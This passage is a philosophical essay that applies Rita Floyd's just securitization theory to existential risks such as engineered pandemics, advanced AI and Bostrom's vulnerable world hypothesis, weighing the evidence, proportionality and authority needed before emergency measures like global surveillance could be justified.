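On pandemics, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters in 2025 about a smaller event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most had not expected models to do so before 2030, but tests run alongside the study suggested that one released in April 2025 already had. Forecasters in the tournament had also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These errors are a reason to distrust both groups' forecasts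 of how fast AI improves, although their estimates of the danger could still be right.

A government could not claim to have met Floyd's standard of evidence if it quoted the 20 per cent estimate and left out the 0.12 per cent one. Averaging the two wouldn't help much, because the average would also be a guess. Expert opinion alone does not seem strong enough to establish that AI or engineered pathogens, as general categories, are objective existential threats to humanity now.

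Evidence about a particular case could be much stronger. If inspectors found a group growing a modified smallpox virus, they could test the virus and question the group, and the people nearby would have a just cause on familiar grounds. The same could be true of a particular AI system if tests showed that it could and probably would do enormous harm. This suggests that for new technologies, a just cause will usually arise from a specific discovery, but that discovery may come too late for anyone to act on it.

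### Is a risk a threat?

Some security scholars would classify engineered pandemics in general as risks rather than threats. Olaf Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), argues that the politics of threats and the politics of risks work differently. For Corry, a threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an approaching army, and the natural response is to defend against it. A risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is long-term precaution. He calls the politics of risks "riskification" and thinks it has different advantages and dangers from securitization. The "risk" in "existential risk" has the everyday meaning, so an existential risk can be either a threat or a risk in Corry's sense.

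The distinction between a threat and a risk depends less on probability than on how much people know about the source of the harm. Asteroid 2024 YR4 was an improbable threat, because astronomers had identified it and knew its orbit and the date it might hit. An engineered pandemic in the coming decades is a risk, whatever its probability, because no one knows who would make it, which microbe they would use or when it would happen. Roe uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show both ways of thinking. The fear that Saddam Hussein would acquire more weapons of mass destruction and attack his neighbours was about a threat, while the fear that such weapons might reach some unknown terrorist group was about a risk. An invasion could remove Saddam, but officials could only manage the possibility that an unknown group would get hold of a weapon.

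Floyd doubts that one set of principles can cover both milder management and exceptional measures. In the 2021 interview, however, she allows that principles like hers might apply to riskification if the management uses extraordinary measures. This seems right, because someone the police detain to make an unknown future attack less likely loses as much freedom as someone they detain to stop a known attack.

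Risks still fit the theory poorly. Floyd's rules of conduct require executors to aim measures only at the threat, which is feasible when the threat is a canister in a water pipe. If the danger is the spread of biological knowledge, almost every student, laboratory and supplier is part of the conditions that make harm possible, and it is hard to say whom officials should leave alone. An essay on E-International Relations makes the related argument that pre-emption is inherently tied to exceptional rule, because officials are trying to tame a radically uncertain future. That task has no obvious end, since some uncertainty always remains.

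### Hidden intentions and slow harms

In the master's thesis *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) doubts that actors can reliably tell real threats from imagined ones. Floyd does not require complete certainty, but in Rataj's view she does not say how much certainty is enough or who should decide.

Rataj concentrates on threats from hostile states. To assess these, Floyd would have actors compare an adversary's words with its actions and then examine its capabilities, such as its weapons, manpower and military budget. But frightened states and aggressive ones can behave alike. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state buys weapons for defence, its neighbour sees preparations for attack and arms itself too, and both feel less safe although neither wanted a war. Capabilities are also hard to measure from outside, because states hide them and because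 morale and leadership cannot be counted.

Rataj's objection is serious for some existential risks but irrelevant to others, such as an asteroid, which has no intentions to misread. A state that suspects a rival of building a biological weapon, or of racing ahead with dangerous AI, does face the problem she describes, and its emergency response could start the arms race it was meant to prevent. However, her argument shows only that such threats are hard to establish. It is therefore sensible to require better evidence for acting against a suspected enemy than for acting against an asteroid.

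Some constructivist scholars make the more radical claim that nobody can separate a threat from the way people talk about it. Floyd answers that if no threats were real, no securitization could ever be justified, and there would be no reason to examine individual cases. Critics of emergency powers would also lose an argument. Officials who believe that immigrants are dangerous are unlikely to relent because a scholar describes the bad effects of securitization. Floyd thinks it is best to start by showing them that immigrants do not pose a threat, which is possible only if claims about threats can be true or false.

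Another objection is that some disasters never have a moment of emergency. Damage to the climate accumulates over decades, and so might a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Wolfendale's *White Supremacy as an Existential Threat* is a useful comparison because it describes a danger that has lasted for generations, and she doesn't give a date when it began. Floyd accepted this as a good application of her own theory. So a threat doesn't have to be sudden, although slow harm gives ordinary politics more time to work.

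Governments can also speak of catastrophe for years while keeping to ordinary policy. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a 2012 article, describes how leaders spoke of climate change in apocalyptic terms but responded with piecemeal, technical measures of the sort that risk managers favour. In Floyd's terms, this is at most a rhetorical securitization. Floyd thinks it at least possible that climate change will become serious enough to make securitization the right option, and that acting earlier might avoid harsher measures later.

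### The case for precaution

Advocates of precaution think it is a mistake to wait for a sufficiently high probability when the harm would be irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this argument to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They note that most experts who warn about extinction do not claim that it is likely, only that nobody can rule it out. Under the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm. Druzin et al. regard this as a general principle of international law. They argue that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI now, although they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact scope.

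A government could accept all of this and still have no just cause for emergency measures. Most precautionary measures, such as safety tests, licences and liability rules, count as politicization, which does not require an objective existential threat. A 1 per cent chance of disaster seems an excellent reason to require a safety inspection, but a poor reason to detain people without trial.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower and more demanding idea, the anti-catastrophe principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). For dangers whose worst outcome is catastrophic and whose probability nobody can responsibly estimate, he recommends the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that allowing a technology could at worst kill a hundred million people, while banning it could at worst cost a trillion dollars. Under maximin, the government would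 ban it, however good the best outcome of allowing it might be. Sunstein adds that the costs of precautions still matter.

This principle seems to apply to AI because the estimates diverge so widely. But emergency measures can also have a catastrophic worst outcome. Sweeping surveillance might prevent a disaster, or it might let a government build a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, which is itself an existential catastrophe. When both acting and not acting could end in catastrophe, maximin offers little guidance. Sunstein makes a similar objection to stronger versions of the precautionary principle, since regulation creates its own risks. His principle therefore works best for measures that are cheap, limited and reversible, and these rarely need justification under Floyd's theory.

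Precaution and just securitization conflict only when ordinary measures are too weak and firm evidence would arrive too late. An AI system that became uncontrollable within days might be an example. If nobody could have shown the danger in advance, Floyd's threshold would have forbidden the emergency measures that could have prevented it. But a lower threshold could permit emergency measures against threats that don't exist. The invaders of Iraq, for example, never found the stockpiles they had warned about. It seems better to keep the threshold and spend heavily on finding evidence sooner. Enormous stakes can count in the actor's favour when it weighs good against harm, but they do not turn a weakly supported fear into an objective threat.

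### Humanity, civilisation and people not yet born

Even when a threat is well established, securitization needs a just referent object. The human species is not on Floyd's list of possible referent objects, but this makes little difference when the danger is that everyone alive will die, because every living person is a just referent object.

A virus that made everyone permanently sterile but did no other harm would kill nobody, yet humanity would be extinct within about a century. Losing any possibility of having children, in a society that was slowly emptying, would plausibly leave people unable to live as human beings should. On Floyd's account, that is enough for a just cause, so emergency measures against the virus could be justly motivated by the interests of the people alive at the time.

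Civilisation is harder to justify protecting because, as a social order, it would have to pass the basic-needs test, which includes autonomy. Hundreds of millions of people are hungry, and many more live under dictatorships. If she applies the standard to the world as strictly as she applies it to states, civilisation may not qualify. This seems to be a limited problem, because an actor can protect farms, hospitals and power stations for the sake of the people who need them to stay alive, without claiming that the whole world order deserves to survive.

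A permanent loss of humanity's potential could also be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone or threatening their basic needs. For example, everyone might be healthy, free and reasonably content in a world where science has stopped for good and nobody will ever achieve much that is new. Under the basic-needs test, this loss could not justify emergency measures.

Floyd does not explicitly mention future people in her test, although she clearly cares about them. In the 2021 interview, she complains that American environmental security in the 1990s mostly meant cleaning up toxic military bases and did not make the environment safer for present and future generations. People living in 2150 will need food, health and freedom as much as anyone does now. If present actions are likely to make the land they depend on uninhabitable, denying them protection because of their date of birth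 would be arbitrary.

People who will never exist are not a just referent object under Floyd's test, because they have no basic needs, such as food or freedom, that an emergency could protect. Many writers on existential risk think the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all the generations that would otherwise have followed, and they may be right that this loss would be immense. But a government that wanted to declare an emergency against extinction would have to justify it by the needs of people who are alive or will be.

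## Do enormous stakes make any measure proportionate?

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, an enormous loss even without counting future generations. With so much at stake, slightly reducing a small risk of extinction can outweigh a great deal of harm from emergency measures, so macro-proportionality may rule out almost none of them.

Suppose an emergency measure cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth and does harm equal to one million deaths. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected toll in a population of 8 billion is 80 million deaths. The measure saves a tenth of that, or 8 million expected lives, which outweighs the harm. If the risk is 0.001 per cent, the measure saves only 8,000 expected lives, and the harm is greater. The good and the harm balance at a risk of 0.125 per cent, or 1 in 800.

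Counting future people changes the result. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on existential risk, cites a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people (10,000 trillion) could live in the future if humanity survives and never leaves Earth.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives gained, with 10<sup>16</sup> future people | Harm of the measure |
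|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 10 trillion | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 8,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |

If future people are counted, the measure passes in both cases, and would pass at any risk above one in a billion. Cremer and Kemp quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If a prize is large enough, even a minuscule chance of winning it can justify great sacrifices. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the offer is so large that its expected value still exceeds the wallet's. Cremer and Kemp say that researchers usually reply that the risk from advanced AI is high enough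 to take seriously anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what to do about dangers that really are improbable.

### Just cause comes before the arithmetic

Floyd's theory partly answers this, because an actor must have a just cause before weighing proportionality. The just referent condition removes the column for future people, because people who will never exist have no basic needs to protect. The just reason condition rules out the 0.001 per cent case as too improbable, and it may rule out the 1 per cent case too. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend a simple threshold or plausibility test to screen out highly improbable dangers.

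Very low probabilities need careful handling, however, because a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point. Suppose experts calculate a risk of 0.001 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their model is wrong, and the risk is 5 per cent if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.05 per cent, roughly fifty times the experts' figure. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a real modelling error, in the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought it could reach 8, but it was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

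A threshold also has an awkward consequence when there are many dangers. If six unrelated dangers each had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity and the threshold were 5 per cent, none would justify an emergency, although the chance of at least one occurring would be almost 6 per cent. An actor could treat them as a single threat, much as Wolfendale combines policing, courts and health care in her account of white supremacy, but her examples share a cause. If unrelated dangers could be added together, a government could reach any threshold by listing enough of them.

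The threshold also does not limit how much harm a government may do once a danger has crossed it. If a measure cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent, it would save an expected 160 million lives, and macro-proportionality would allow the measure to cause 100 million deaths.

### Long shots and better alternatives

Floyd follows the philosopher Helen Frowe in discounting the good an actor hopes for by the chance of achieving it. In the 1 per cent case, if the measure has only a one-in-ten chance of working, its 8 million expected lives fall to 800,000, and it is disproportionate. This is a useful check on measures that sound impressive but rarely work. The discount would not be enough if future people counted, because at a risk of 0.001 per cent, a measure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working would still gain 10 million expected lives.

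Comparing the measure with ordinary policy may be a stronger limit. Suppose ordinary regulation could cut the 1 per cent risk by 9 per cent with almost no harm, saving 7.2 million expected lives. The emergency measure would save 800,000 more but take a million lives. Read literally, Floyd's conditions permit it, because its total good exceeds its harm and it is slightly more likely than regulation to prevent extinction. It seems better to count as good only what the emergency measure adds to the best less harmful option. The measure would then fail if only living people count, but if 10<sup>16</sup> future people are included, the extra reduction in risk would be worth about 1 trillion expected lives and the measure would pass.

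### Who bears the harm?

The rules of conduct apply however high the stakes are, but they restrict how officials cause harm more than how much harm they cause. If a government tries to stop an outbreak by having soldiers shoot anyone who leaves home, including healthy people who pose no danger, it violates the right to life. Suppose it instead closes ports and factories, and as many people die because food and medicine run short. The government didn't target anyone, so it may not have broken the human rights rule. It still has to use the least harmful effective measure, but if every alternative is worse, the rules of conduct permit the closures.

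Just war theorists also distinguish harms by whether the victim is liable to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war, killing a person who is "liable" to be killed does not wrong them, usually because they have lost the protection of their right to life. Many philosophers now base liability on responsibility for a wrongful threat. A bystander who is not responsible keeps that right, and killing them can be permissible only if the good achieved is great enough to override it. Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, calls this a "lesser evil" justification, which philosophers increasingly use for harm to people who have not forfeited their rights.

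The calculation changes if bystanders count for more. In the trolley case Frowe uses, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people and kills one workman. At that ratio, a measure that kills a million bystanders has to save at least 5 million people, and the measure in the 1 per cent case passes. If each bystander's death required ten lives saved, it would fail. There is no agreed ratio, and in Floyd's summary of her theory, macro-proportionality compares good with harm without separating the two kinds of victim. Separating them would make the condition stricter and more plausible.

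For existential risks, it may be hard to say who is a bystander. The encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty in war. Up to a quarter of the people in a modern industrialized country may work in war-related industries, and many more pay taxes or vote. If a small contribution to the war made someone liable to attack, most of the population would be liable, but if only a large contribution did, many soldiers would be protected too. A terrorist who is building a biological weapon is responsible for the threat, but a student who learns the same laboratory technique is not, even though the technique makes the weapon possible. Governments shouldn't be able to make emergency measures easier to justify by treating everyone with dangerous knowledge as part of the threat.

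### Supreme emergencies

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that a very large danger can override even the rule against attacking civilians. He calls such a danger a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill, and says it must be both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. His main example is the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain seemed to have no other way to resist a Nazi victory. Walzer thought this justification had lapsed well before the war ended, so he condemned most of the bombing.

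According to *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund 2011), critics often say that Walzer's exception contradicts his rejection of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, and his condemnation of terrorism by groups that are not states. Lund replies that the exception is tightly limited and fits Walzer's belief in the value of political communities. Primoratz finds Walzer's position too vague. He keeps its structure but permits the deliberate killing of civilians only to prevent a "moral disaster", a much narrower category than Walzer's, so he considers such killing almost absolutely wrong.

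Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, argues that leaders don't need an exception to the rules protecting civilians. In a supreme emergency, proportionality already lets them accept greater risks to enemy civilians, as long as they attack military targets and the civilian deaths are only a foreseen side effect. His solution is structured like Floyd's theory, in which higher stakes can justify more harm overall but don't let executors do whatever they like. It would still permit closing the ports and factories, though.

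Human extinction would be even worse than a Nazi victory, so if Walzer's exception is ever valid, it should cover some existential threats. It would still apply in far fewer cases than the arithmetic in the table. A government could not invoke it against a danger that might appear in fifty years, or one it could handle another way. An incoming asteroid, or a lethal engineered virus that was already spreading, might qualify.

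Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether an enemy could also invoke the supreme emergency exception. This is a serious problem for existential risks. If one state were permitted to attack civilians because it believed a rival's AI project would destroy humanity, the rival could claim the same permission. Both might be sincere, and at least one would probably be wrong. Floyd has no separate rule for supreme emergencies, but the moral exemptions she considers for her rules of conduct could serve a similar purpose. Those exemptions should require at least as much urgency and evidence as Walzer does.

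### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper shows how concern for civilization's survival can lead towards drastic measures. He compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning harmful to some degree. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

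Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb with glass, metal and a battery. Actual bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his example, secrecy would eventually fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and governments couldn't remove the materials from everyday life. Even if most people never used such a bomb, a few among billions would.

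The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems of international cooperation, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting mass destruction. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today that death toll would be about 1.2 billion people, so civilization could be devastated without humanity going extinct.

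Different black balls call for different responses. If weapons of mass destruction became easy to make, Bostrom thinks states might need extremely effective preventive policing. If instead states had strong incentives to strike first, they would need strong global governance, and domestic surveillance could even make war between them more likely. A technology could also be catastrophic because millions of people each do a little damage with it, as in a much worse version of global warming, or because it causes an accident that nobody foresaw.

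Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If software detects suspicious behaviour, a "freedom officer" looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and people and software watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. Governments without such a system might turn to "preemptive incarceration", locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting a city-destroying act. After a few cities had been destroyed, he suggests, people might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

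Waiting for the danger to appear may leave too little time to respond. A blogger could publish instructions for a simple weapon within days of a scientific discovery, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use its full powers.

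Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he says, that is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but other considerations might outweigh it. He also suggests starting with more modest measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

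### Does the conditional form make the argument safe?

Cremer and Kemp doubt that these qualifications are enough. They object that a paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, is more than a thought experiment, and that Bostrom also promoted its ideas in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. They fear that aspiring autocrats could use the ideas to undermine democratic institutions. They think the prospect of extinction is a perfect excuse for the "Stomp Reflex", their term for governments using emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. They point out that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons, and to greatly expand official secrecy.

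Cremer and Kemp also question whether drastic measures work. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. This should make governments cautious, but it doesn't show that emergency powers caused the extra deaths, because countries that rely on them may also have weaker public services. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Bostrom's system would be far more intrusive than existing programmes, so their failure would not prove that his would fail. Its proponents should still have to show that it would work.

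Some of the criticism of the 2019 paper is unfair. Cremer and Kemp say that Bostrom treats halting certain technologies as unrealistic and catastrophically harmful, but he says this about ending technological development as a whole. He favours holding back some dangerous research, such as laser methods of enriching uranium. He also lists many of the dangers of surveillance that they do, including the entrenchment of despotic regimes. This partly answers the criticism, but not the worry about misuse, because a government that wants new powers can quote his argument for surveillance and leave out the conditions.

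The economist Robin Hanson questions the premise in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or similar means. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy. The lack of a trend is not decisive, since a black ball could come without one. But without a trend or a known technology, it is hard to see what evidence could establish a just cause in advance.

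### Would global surveillance pass Floyd's conditions?

This assessment is independent, since neither Floyd's theory nor Bostrom's paper was written to settle the question. Universal surveillance would clearly be an extraordinary measure. If governments introduced it today, it would fail the condition of just reason, because nobody has identified a technology that lets ordinary people destroy cities with common materials, and uncertainty about future inventions is not an objective existential threat.

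Now suppose scientists discover that anyone can make a city-destroying bomb from household materials. Several cities have already been attacked, and no one can restrict the materials. There would then be a just reason, and the people in danger would be a just referent object. Right intention would still be a problem. Each government would have to meet that condition for itself, and a worldwide system would depend on many governments, some of which would want it mainly to control their opponents.

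Surveillance could pass or fail the test of macro-proportionality, depending partly on how likely the bombings are. Suppose that without surveillance, bombings would kill 1.2 billion people over several decades, and that surveillance would prevent half of those deaths, saving 600 million lives. If the system also had a 5 per cent chance of creating a worldwide tyranny that lasted for generations, the expected number of living people subjected to it would be 400 million. The system would pass even if such a life were as bad as death. But if the bombings had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, the expected number of lives saved would be 30 million, and the system would fail if a life under tyranny were even a tenth as bad as death. Bostrom mentions that surveillance could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and might pay for itself. Floyd's theory would not count these benefits, because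 they are not part of the just cause.

The system would also need to be extremely accurate. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that detected 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would miss 80 plotters and flag 8 million innocent people. Stopping the other 7,920 would be an enormous achievement if each plotter could destroy one city, but the system would almost certainly fail if each could release a virus that killed billions, because a single missed plotter could cause the catastrophe.

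Accuracy also matters for the rules of conduct. Asking a flagged person to explain what they are doing causes much less harm than arresting them. Preemptively imprisoning people on a 1 per cent probability of guilt would violate their right to freedom from arbitrary detention, because about 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. Officials would be allowed to record people's movements only to find bombs, not to catch thieves or dissidents. Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard that would require several independent bodies to approve access to the recordings and would show officials only the information they need. This would help, but governments might control the bodies meant to restrain them.

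Global surveillance could therefore be justified only if governments had strong evidence of a particular weapon that ordinary people could make, could not stop it by less harmful means, such as controlling materials, and could build a system that was highly accurate and hard to abuse. If the weapon remained easy to make and nobody found a defence, the surveillance might never end. Governments would have to build the standby version before they had this evidence. They can prepare without it by monitoring disease outbreaks, improving air filters and checking who orders dangerous materials, but none of these would stop a weapon as simple as Bostrom's glass and battery.

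## Who may declare an emergency on behalf of humanity?

Someone would have to order any emergency measure meant to protect everyone, such as a worldwide surveillance system. Just war theory requires a legitimate authority, usually a sovereign state, but Floyd drops this requirement. Under her theory, anyone who meets her five starting conditions may securitize, whether or not the people affected chose that actor or agreed to the plan.

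### Why Floyd leaves out authority and consent

The Copenhagen School held that groups other than states can securitize, including national, religious and racial groups, and Floyd adopted this view. A rule that only legitimate states may declare an emergency would make any securitization by these other groups unjust from the start. Some just war theorists avoid the same problem with rebels by requiring only that they represent the people they fight for. Floyd considers even this looser requirement unnecessary because she thinks two of her conditions, right intention and just referent, already exclude self-serving emergencies.

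Not requiring official permission is most useful when the state itself is the danger, because a government that was killing people could refuse them permission to resist.

But meeting the two conditions does not establish legitimate authority. They concern what an actor wants and what it is protecting, and a well-meaning actor can meet both without any right to decide for other people. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that her town needs a quarantine, and she persuades armed friends to block the roads while the council delays. If nothing milder would work as well, Floyd's conditions might permit the roadblock. Many residents would still think the doctor had made a decision that belonged to the town.

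The omission surprised Loader because he studies policing and punishment, where legitimacy has become central. People judge a police force partly by whether it had the authority to act and treated them fairly, even when it arrested the right person. Floyd's reply that the basic-needs test serves the same purpose is not convincing here, because the doctor's neighbours clearly deserve protection but nobody has consulted them.

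### What the omission permits

Wolfendale tested the theory on Black Lives Matter, a protest movement against racist violence that is active in the United States, Britain and Canada. Floyd's examples of non-state actors are smaller and more tightly organized, such as the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd. Floyd seems to agree with the Copenhagen School that a group must be "sufficiently organized", but she doesn't define the phrase. Wolfendale argues that Black Lives Matter qualifies despite its loose structure, because it supports coordinated action in many places. The movement also doesn't have to show that it represents all African Americans, since Floyd rejected that requirement.

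Floyd permits non-state actors to defy the state when it fails in its duty to protect people from an objective existential threat. Wolfendale thinks American institutions have failed in this duty and are part of the threat. The movement could therefore have a just cause for extraordinary measures such as civil disobedience, sabotage and perhaps violence, within the rules of conduct. She doesn't call for any of this, and her doubts about the chance-of-success condition leave open whether such measures would be justified.

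The omission seems right in this case. African Americans disagree about politics as much as any other large group, and if a movement had to prove it spoke for all of them, hardly anyone could resist. The movement's members are also defending themselves, and they share the consequences if they are wrong.

A small group that claims to defend humanity acts on behalf of 8 billion people, nearly all of whom have never heard of it. If activists sabotage a laboratory because they think the research there could cause human extinction, they are taking a risk for all of those people.

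Letting each group decide for itself also creates a statistical problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty groups could each sabotage the laboratory, which is in fact harmless, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is about to cause a catastrophe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group attacks is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. If eleven of the twenty had to agree first, the chance would be less than one in a billion. Real groups read the same reports and repeat each other's mistakes, so a vote would help, but much less than in this example.

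Floyd's theory can deal with part of the problem without a rule about authority. If nineteen equally careful groups have examined the laboratory and found nothing alarming, their findings are evidence the twentieth group must consider before it claims a just reason. This works only if the groups share what they know, and saboteurs usually work in secret.

### How a decision is made

In the Copenhagen School's original account, as Roe reads it, securitization is exceptional because leaders cut short the usual debate and act fast. Floyd instead looks at how much harm the measures do. Roe objects that a legislature can debate at length and still pass a harsh law, so in his view harmful measures don't reliably distinguish securitization from ordinary politics.

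Floyd replies that a harsh law passed after ordinary debate is not a securitization unless someone has also declared a threat. She also doubts that anyone can separate process from outcome as Roe does, because the transfer of power to a small elite is itself an outcome of securitization. Wæver lists this transfer among securitization's inevitable bad effects.

Floyd seems to be right about the definition, but Roe's distinction shows a gap in her moral theory. Two democracies could impose the same curfew against the same epidemic, one after a vote in parliament and the other by decree, even though its parliament was sitting and could have voted that afternoon. If everything else is equal, both curfews satisfy Floyd's conditions, but people in the second country seem to have an additional complaint, which is that their parliament was bypassed.

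The legal scholar Fiona de Londras found a different gap when she considered counterterrorism since 2001. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions required states to set up biometric databases and to make airlines hand over passenger data. Because governments meant these changes to be permanent, de Londras doubts that they count as "emergency" measures. If they don't, then under Floyd's theory they are either ordinary politics or not covered. De Londras finds both results troubling, because the international rules leave national parliaments little room to debate the measures.

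Floyd accepts the criticism. She says a theory for this milder, managerial kind of security would have to give more weight to fair procedure, including the audience's consent, and should try to make securitization more democratic. It seems odd, though, that consent should matter more for passenger databases than for detention. A shortage of time could explain the difference in some cases, but Floyd told Loader that emergencies often leave time to deliberate. A modest addition to her theory would require actors to seek consent when they have time, and otherwise to put the measures to a vote soon afterwards. Groups resisting their own government can't hold a vote, so their duty could be to consult the people they claim to defend.

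### Emergencies on the scale of humanity

A parliament can consent on behalf of a country, but no equivalent body exists for the world. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver 2009) addresses this puzzle for the Copenhagen School. It explains that most securitization takes place between states and similar groups, which readily see each other as threats, and that claims about the whole international system have more difficulty finding an audience. It uses the term "macrosecuritization" for larger-scale securitization, in which many states organize their security policies around one overarching threat. The Cold War is the clearest example, because each bloc treated the other as a danger to an entire way of life. In principle, the referent object could be the planet or all of humanity.

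Sears's 2020 article compares two existing approaches to security policy. National security protects the state, and human security protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears argues that neither is designed for the survival of the species, and that thinking in terms of national security could even increase the danger. For example, a state that builds more nuclear weapons to protect itself may make a war that destroys everyone more likely. He wanted governments to adopt "existential security", which takes humankind as the referent object and looks for the exceptional measures needed to protect it. He thought the logic of security would stay the same even though the thing it protected was much larger.

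Sears later asked why states had repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival, a pattern he called "macrosecuritization failure". In his dissertation, he concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. A tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract.

The early history of nuclear and biological weapons fits this explanation fairly well. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. By 1972 the two countries had agreed on a treaty banning biological weapons. But the agreement was not enough, since the anthrax that escaped in Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a weapons programme that the treaty prohibited.

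Other researchers are also pessimistic about the record. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) presents the atomic bomb as a warning about how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (2025) proposes starting with repairing relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together.

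Sears's finding is about who is able to act for humanity, not who is entitled to. The states whose agreement matters most also own most of the nuclear weapons and have strong reasons to overlook the dangers they create.

### Who counts as humanity?

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, the scholar who coined "riskification", replied to Sears in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (2023). They credit him with the first serious attempt to say what security means in the study of existential risk, but doubt that the concept of security can be extended from states to the human species without carrying over its history. Modern security policy developed in the 1940s around national sovereignty, with its division between "us" and "them", and they fear that a planetary version would covertly introduce the idea of a world state.

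Hobson and Corry worry mainly about the word "humanity". It suggests a single group with a single interest, although some people do far more than others to create extreme risks, and some are far more exposed to them. Colonial powers also used the word to exclude people, by classing them as "savages" who belonged to nature. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry expect that to be "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. Powerful countries could then present their own interests as everyone's.

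Floyd's theory answers part of this question. She values every human being individually, so an actor cannot leave some people out of humanity or sacrifice them for the good of "civilization". But macro-proportionality compares total good with total harm, and totals don't show who bears the harm.

Suppose the great powers restrict trade in laboratory equipment to prevent an engineered pandemic. The restrictions save an expected 1 million lives, spread evenly over a world of 8 billion people. They also cause 200,000 deaths, all in poorer countries with 1 billion inhabitants, where hospitals can no longer test for ordinary diseases. The measure easily passes a test based on total lives, since it saves five times as many people as it kills. But only an eighth of the lives saved, 125,000, are in the poorer countries, which lose 200,000 and so would be better off without the restrictions.

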